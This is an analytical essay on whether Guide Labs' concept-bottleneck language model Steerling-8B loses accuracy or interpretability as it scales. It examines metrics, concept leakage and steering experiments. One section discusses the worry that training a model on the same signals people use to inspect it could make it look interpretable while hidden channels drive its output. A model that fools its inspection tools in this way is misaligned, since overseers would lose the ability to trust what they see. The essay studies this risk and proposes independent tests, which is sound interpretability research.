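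The LSTM result is probably a poor predictor of how Guide Labs' module scales. An LSTM has to compress all earlier tokens into a state of limited size, whereas a transformer can attend to each one directly, and the module doesn't change that. A strict bottleneck is more like an LSTM because it also limits how much information can pass through, though at the output instead of across time.

In Guide Labs' own experiments, the fitted slopes were steeper with the module, so the results don't confirm that the exponent stays fixed. If the fixed library caused the steeper slopes, the underlying exponents could still be equal, but these runs can't establish that.

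An architecture can raise the irreducible loss without changing the scaling exponent, so an unchanged exponent doesn't guarantee an acceptable penalty. This matters most for strict bottlenecks, which can raise the irreducible loss by discarding information.

### Rudin's argument and the Rashomon set

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that interpretability has to reduce accuracy. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and researchers call this collection the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand, which a developer can choose with little or no loss of accuracy.

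Later work supports the first premise. Madsen et al. cite Fisher et al. (2018), who defined the set as all models within a small tolerance of the best one, and Semenova et al. (2022), who found that such sets are large in practice.

Madsen and colleagues use the Rashomon set as a reason to distrust post-hoc explanations. Two models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree even about whether a feature raises or lowers a prediction, so a perfect explanation of one may not hold for the other. Fixing the concept library before training at least ensures that every run describes its predictions with the same list of concepts. They also cite Rudin's paper as a source for the concern that interpretability necessarily reduces capability, although she rejects that view.

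Rudin's argument works best for tables of meaningful measurements, such as a defendant's age and number of previous arrests. Chance limits how well anyone can predict a new arrest from such data, so a few readable rules may do as well as a complicated model. There are several reasons to doubt that the argument carries over to language:

- Language models are still improving with compute, so "about equally well" has to mean something much stricter. For a large model, even a small gap in loss can correspond to a large factor in compute.
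- A model of language needs a great deal of knowledge. Michaud and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a conversation between two physicists, which requires knowing much about physics. No short list of rules could hold that, so the most we can hope for is a model that people can partly understand.
- Large Rashomon sets are a feature of overparameterised networks, which have capacity to spare. A compute-optimal language model has about 20 training tokens for every parameter, and Liu and colleagues suggest that language models are underfitting, with far more features than dimensions. An added constraint then competes for scarce capacity.
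- An interpretable model with the same loss may exist but take much more compute to find, as weight-sparse transformers do.

With a leaky design, an equally good model trivially exists, because one could attach Guide Labs' module to any trained transformer, even with random concept embeddings, without changing its predictions. The more useful question is whether any of the equally good models have concepts that mean what their names suggest.

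In one of the company's small experiments, two models that differed only in their teacher forcing predicted text about equally well, but one had far more meaningful concepts. This suggests that Rudin's argument can apply to language models, though only at 1.5 billion parameters. However, removing the residual clearly raised the loss, so training with that budget did not produce an equally good model that relied on concepts alone.

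### Who holds which position?

Adebayo is the most optimistic. In the March 2026 version of his essay, he writes that people widely assumed large interpretable models were impossible "without sacrificing performance", and that Guide Labs has disproved this. His evidence is that Steerling-8B's benchmark results are within range of models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data. But without a matched ordinary model, those comparisons can't show that the module doesn't reduce performance.

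In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues, including Adebayo, made the weaker claim that the penalty is small and fixed, and concluded that a frontier-grade interpretable model is feasible. Their matched experiments are better evidence than the benchmarks, but the estimated gap of 0.2 to 0.6 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs is hard to describe as small, let alone as no sacrifice.

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, who build interpretable models themselves, ruled out weight-sparse transformers as a practical design for frontier models. That design restricts the whole network, so their doubts don't directly contradict Guide Labs' claims about a module at the end of the network.

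The optimists and the sceptics disagree less about strict bottlenecks than their slogans suggest. Ismail and Adebayo's protein team thought an unlabelled channel was unavoidable, and Guide Labs later chose to keep the residual.

Liu and colleagues don't take a side on the interpretability tax, but their 2025 advice to encourage superposition would lead developers away from designs that try to separate concepts. Michaud and colleagues see more promise in interpreting networks after training. If their hypothesis is right, understanding a network reduces to listing its quanta, and researchers could then perhaps translate these into something like code. A long tail of quanta would make that list hard to complete too, but an incomplete list made after training wouldn't raise the model's loss.

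### Strict and leaky designs

The table shows what each argument implies for the two kinds of bottleneck.

| Argument | Strict bottleneck | Leaky bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Long tail | Higher floor once the model outgrows its list | No higher floor, since other channels can carry what the list omits |
| Superposition | Smaller exponent if the design also limits overlap between features | Little effect if the module acts only on the last hidden state |
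| Stable exponents | Little reassurance, because the floor can still rise | A constant compute factor, perhaps with an overhead that fades |
| Rashomon set | An equally good model may not exist, or may take far more compute to find | An equally good model exists, but its concepts may explain little |

The arguments for a growing penalty therefore apply mainly to strict bottlenecks, and the arguments for a fixed or vanishing penalty apply mainly to leaky ones. But a design can lie anywhere between the two. Guide Labs discourages reliance on the residual by applying dropout to it, at a rate of 0.3 in the scaling experiments. At a rate of 1, the residual would disappear during training, and the model would have to learn to predict from its concepts alone. Even if the penalty is constant at a rate of 0.3, it could grow with scale at a higher rate.

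## Could the cost appear as lost interpretability instead of higher loss?

A model with an escape channel can keep its loss low by sending information through it instead of through its labelled concepts. In Guide Labs' design tests, for example, reducing teacher forcing for known concepts to zero did not change text prediction, but the concepts matched their names much less closely.

A constant gap in loss is therefore not very reassuring on its own. If the gap stayed at 0.1 nats as models grew, but the share of each prediction that came from named concepts fell from 50 to 5 percent, the larger models would be giving up the same amount of loss for much less interpretability. A proper test would compare losses at the same level of interpretability, which requires a way to measure it.

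### Four metrics

Madsen and colleagues calculate four metrics on held-out text:

- Concept loss measures how well the module detects the labelled concepts, using the same formula as in training. Lower is better.
- Independence loss measures how strongly the known part k̂ and the unknown part û vary together from token to token. Lower is better.
- Concept contribution is the concept share from the design tests. Higher is better.
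- Known-concept alignment is the name match from the same tests, as judged by a language model. Higher is better.

For a token y, the concept contribution is

(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the earlier example, "olive" received 1.4 points from the known concept, 0.6 from the unknown one and 0.5 from the residual, so the concept contribution is 2.0/2.5, or 0.8.

### How the metrics change with scale

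All four metrics improve with compute in both concept families. Madsen and colleagues fitted each one with a curve that levels off, using compute as the only input. These curves explain 49 to 75 percent of the variance between checkpoints. A second set, with model size and training tokens as separate inputs, explains 62 to 94 percent. Some of that increase is automatic because the second formula has five adjustable parameters instead of three, but models with equal compute do seem to differ systematically.

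Concept loss and independence loss depend mainly on model size, alignment depends mainly on training tokens, and concept contribution depends on both. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger hidden state has more room to keep concepts apart, while more text clarifies what each concept means. If so, no single split of compute between model size and training tokens is best for all four metrics.

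The fixed size of the library could also explain why interpretability improves with model size. The same library crowds a small model's hidden state far more than a large one's, so concepts should become easier to detect and separate as the model grows, even if nothing else changes. If the library grew with the backbone, much of the improvement might disappear. Neither the claim that larger models are more interpretable nor the claim about their loss has been tested with a library that grows this way.

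Madsen and colleagues also used the diffusion family's curves to forecast Steerling-8B's scores. The table's second column is a rough calculation from their compute-only curves.

| Metric | Small models at 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 to 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 7.1 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
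| Concept contribution | 0.82 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known-concept alignment | 3.6 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted, which is true of the compute-only forecast. But the loss was 2.5 times as high as predicted by the more detailed curve, which the same article recommends. Alignment fell slightly short of both forecasts. The compute-only forecast for concept contribution looks close, but it implied that the residual would supply 8.5 percent of the logit's magnitude. The residual actually supplied 12.4 percent, almost one and a half times as much.

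The Steerling-8B scores come from the checkpoint after mid-training, for which the team had changed the training recipe, partly to improve interpretability. At the end of the main run, independence loss was 1.91, concept contribution was 0.851 and alignment was 3.73. These differ only modestly from the later scores, but the difference means that comparing the later scores with the forecasts doesn't test the effect of scale alone.

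### What a good score shows

Steerling-8B's concept loss of 0.002 doesn't show that its known head works well, because the loss is averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a similar loss. Its loss would be about 0.0012 if a typical chunk has about four labels, as in the tagged sample, or about 0.0023 if it has about eight, as in the tests of Guide Labs' classifier. This doesn't prove that the known head is useless, since the training corpus may have a different number of labels per chunk and heavy masking makes concepts harder to detect. The share of labelled concepts the head finds, and the share of its detections that are correct, would be much more informative, even with imperfect labels.

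The independence loss is also hard to interpret on its own, because it depends on the size of the vectors as well as on how closely they are related. Halving every unknown vector would reduce the loss by three-quarters without changing the correlation. The correlation would therefore allow a fairer comparison between models.

The biggest problem is with concept contribution, because it adds known and unknown concepts together. If the unknown head reproduced the hidden state very well, the contribution could approach 1 while the known concepts did almost nothing. Someone would then still have to work out what the unknown concepts meant, as with a sparse autoencoder.

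Madsen and colleagues report only the combined figure for named and unlabelled concepts in their main results. If the 7 to 18 percent from named concepts in Morishige's example sentence were typical, and calculated in the same way, unlabelled concepts would supply roughly 70 to 80 percent of the logit's magnitude in Steerling-8B. One sentence is very weak evidence, but Guide Labs could calculate the share from named concepts for all its existing checkpoints without training anything. That share would be the most useful number for deciding whether interpretability declines with scale.

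The formula also counts contributions that cancel. If known concepts add 5 points to a logit, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 0.91, even though the net score equals the residual's contribution. Even meaningless concepts can score quite well. If the known and unknown parts were large random numbers of similar size, and the residual cancelled their sum, the metric would average about 0.61. Steerling-8B began its main run near that level, at 0.62, and rose to 0.85, so its concept heads did learn to reproduce much of the hidden state.

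Alignment is the only one of the four metrics that measures whether a concept's effect on the output fits its name. It doesn't measure whether the concept activates in the right places, or whether it matters much when it does. In the 8-billion-parameter run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third of training and then declined, although the changing masking and teacher-forcing schedules may explain this.

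### Do the names mean anything to people?

Guide Labs tested its concept names on people in two stages. In the first, nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in chunks with a given label, without seeing the label. They wrote their own name for each list and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. The sample covered 100 concepts from different subject areas and produced 303 responses. Annotators recognised a concept in 55 percent of responses, rated the list borderline in 27 percent and rated it incoherent or noisy in 17 percent.

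The second stage was the blind comparison mentioned earlier, in which eight annotators gave 1,025 ratings to possible names for 34 of the concepts.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A different concept from a nearby subject | 2.08 |

A few generic filler names averaged 1.62, so the annotators weren't approving every name that sounded plausible. In paired comparisons, an Atlas name had a 62 percent probability of beating a human-written one. The result supports Guide Labs' naming method, but Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technical labels may need expert raters.

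More importantly for the question of cost, the annotators never saw anything from a trained concept model. The word lists came from labelled text, so the study shows that many labels describe the text reasonably well. It doesn't show whether each variable inside Steerling-8B matches its label, and Guide Labs relies on the alignment metric for that.

The judge for that metric is Mistral Small 3.1, which also tagged the original text and named the concepts, so the same word associations could influence both the labels and the scores. When people and the judge rated how relevant tags and concepts were to a small sample of chunks, people scored them about 0.4 points higher, so the judge doesn't seem generally lenient. A simple further check would be to shuffle the names between concepts and measure how far the alignment score falls.

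### Concept leakage

Concept leakage, a term Madsen and colleagues take from Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), could happen because activations are continuous. In the earlier example of a "sports" variable that also carries information about gender, suppose the known head gives "sports" an activation of 0.80 in a passage about a men's team and 0.95 in one about a women's team, and the concept's embedding slightly promotes "she". Both values correctly indicate sport, and for a single activation the difference changes the concept loss by only about 0.000005. But the higher value lowers the text-prediction loss by helping the model predict pronouns. A user who turned "sports" down would then also make "she" less likely, and couldn't tell this from the label.

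Madsen and colleagues distinguish causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness. An attribution is causally faithful if it correctly predicts the effect of editing the variable. It is semantically faithful if the label correctly describes what the variable represents and the labelled parts account for enough of the prediction. The attribution to the leaking "sports" variable is causally faithful but not semantically faithful.

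None of the four metrics would reliably detect this leakage. The words that "sports" promotes most would still be sports words, and the leaked information would count towards concept contribution, so leakage can improve a metric meant to show interpretability. A more direct test would be to predict gender from the concept activations and again from the yes-or-no labels. If the activations predicted it much better, they would contain information about gender that the labels don't.

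One of Guide Labs' examples suggests that labels can be incomplete. When the team tried to suppress the concept for academic and commercial publishing by subtracting it from the logits, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. The concept must normally make those tokens less likely, which is hard to guess from its name. The team solved this by subtracting only the concept's positive effects, which improves suppression but leaves the unexplained negative effects in place.

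Teacher forcing limits leakage during training, but this protection disappears when the model uses its own activations, as it always does after training.

### Overlap late in the large run

Known and unknown concepts can also start to carry the same information, as happened late in the 8-billion-parameter run. The independence loss stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply in the final third and peaked at around 2.7.

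Madsen and colleagues attribute the problem to two training schedules. By the time it appeared, training hid most of the tokens, and the model had to rely more on its own concepts in place of the correct ones. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test the two causes separately. The problem had not appeared in their smaller design tests.

During mid-training, Madsen and colleagues added a penalty on overlap between known concepts and the residual, along with the other changes to the recipe. The independence loss fell by 19 percent, from 1.91 to 1.55. Training the model to follow instructions then raised it to 2.86, higher than the peak in the main run. They suspect it rose because the concepts in a user's question differ more from those in the answer than the concepts in neighbouring chunks of ordinary text differ from each other.

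During the same instruction training, concept contribution improved to 0.893 and alignment to 3.81. Someone who averaged the metrics, or chose the two most intuitive ones, could easily miss that the known and unknown concepts had become harder to separate. This decline matters more than the better score in the forecast table because this version of the model is meant to answer users' questions.

### Labels without causal force?

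A forum post about Guide Labs' release of Steerling-8B raised a more basic objection. Its author compared the training method to "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals people use to inspect it. Such training might teach the model to produce the right labels while something else determines its output. The author worried that Steerling-8B could look interpretable even if its named concepts had no causal effect, and asked interpretability researchers for their views.

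Madsen and colleagues' report doesn't address the post, but it contains two possible replies. One is that each logit is split exactly, so if the residual stays fixed, reducing a concept's activation changes the logit by the amount the attribution gives. This rules out the extreme version of the objection, that the concepts are labels with no connection to the output.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because the module only relabels a hidden state that already determines the prediction. The backbone computation that led to "olive" may have had little to do with the module's concept of Mediterranean cuisine. The attribution would still be arithmetically exact, but it would poorly explain why the model predicted the word.

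The other reply relies on steering experiments. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Madsen and colleagues later tested 72 randomly chosen concepts and compared steering with naming and describing the concept in the prompt. In both tests, a language model scored how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read. The harmonic mean combines the two scores and is low if either is low.

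| Test | Method | Concept score | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | No steering | 0.015 | 1.633 | 0.029 |
| Nguyen | Steering | 0.783 | 1.371 | 0.997 |
| Madsen and colleagues, before mid-training | No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Madsen and colleagues, before mid-training | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Madsen and colleagues, before mid-training | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
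| Madsen and colleagues, after mid-training | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes about, but it somewhat lowers the quality of the text. Nguyen argues that the drop isn't serious, since the text kept 84 percent of its original quality score. In the later test, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but prompting gave better text and a higher combined score.

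These tests show that many concept embeddings point in a meaningful direction, but not that the same concepts caused the model's normal output. The steering method adds a concept's embedding to the hidden state in several transformer layers, before the concept module. Researchers can steer ordinary models in a similar way with directions they find after training, and that doesn't prove those models reason through named concepts.

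The test before mid-training also produced some evidence for the objection. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's own embedding never activated the concept in the module, however strongly the team added it. Madsen and colleagues explain that training had not included this kind of edit. They define an attribution as faithful only for kinds of edits that training has covered, so the model did not yet meet their standard for this kind.

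In response, they added short steering phases to mid-training. One loss trained the model to activate a concept whenever its embedding was present, and another trained it to produce words typical of that concept. In a controlled trial with 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the harmonic mean from 1.09 to 1.19 and left benchmark scores nearly unchanged. The model became easier to control, but after this training, successful steering is weaker evidence of how the model makes its unsteered predictions.

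Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports a more practical test, with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Suppressing concepts and steering responses reduced the share of harmful answers from 80 to 29 percent. In one method, the team recorded the concept activations for the sentence "I cannot help with that". When they imposed these activations on the model as it received a harmful prompt, the model refused.

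This is good evidence that concept activations can control the output. But a list of topics shouldn't be enough to specify a particular sentence, so the activations evidently carry much more detail than the concept names do, perhaps mostly through the unlabelled concepts. The test therefore doesn't show that the names account for this control. Judging the method's usefulness would also require knowing how often it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

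All these steering scores come from Guide Labs. Morishige's outside trial also found that raising a concept's weight changed the subject of the text, but it didn't test whether the attributions were correct. An independent team could choose passages where a named concept contributes heavily to the logits, remove that concept throughout generation and check whether the topic disappears. As a control, it could remove other concepts that contribute just as much. If the topic usually survived removal of the named concept, information about it must also be reaching the output by another route. Repeating the test on small and large models would show whether that happens more often as models grow.
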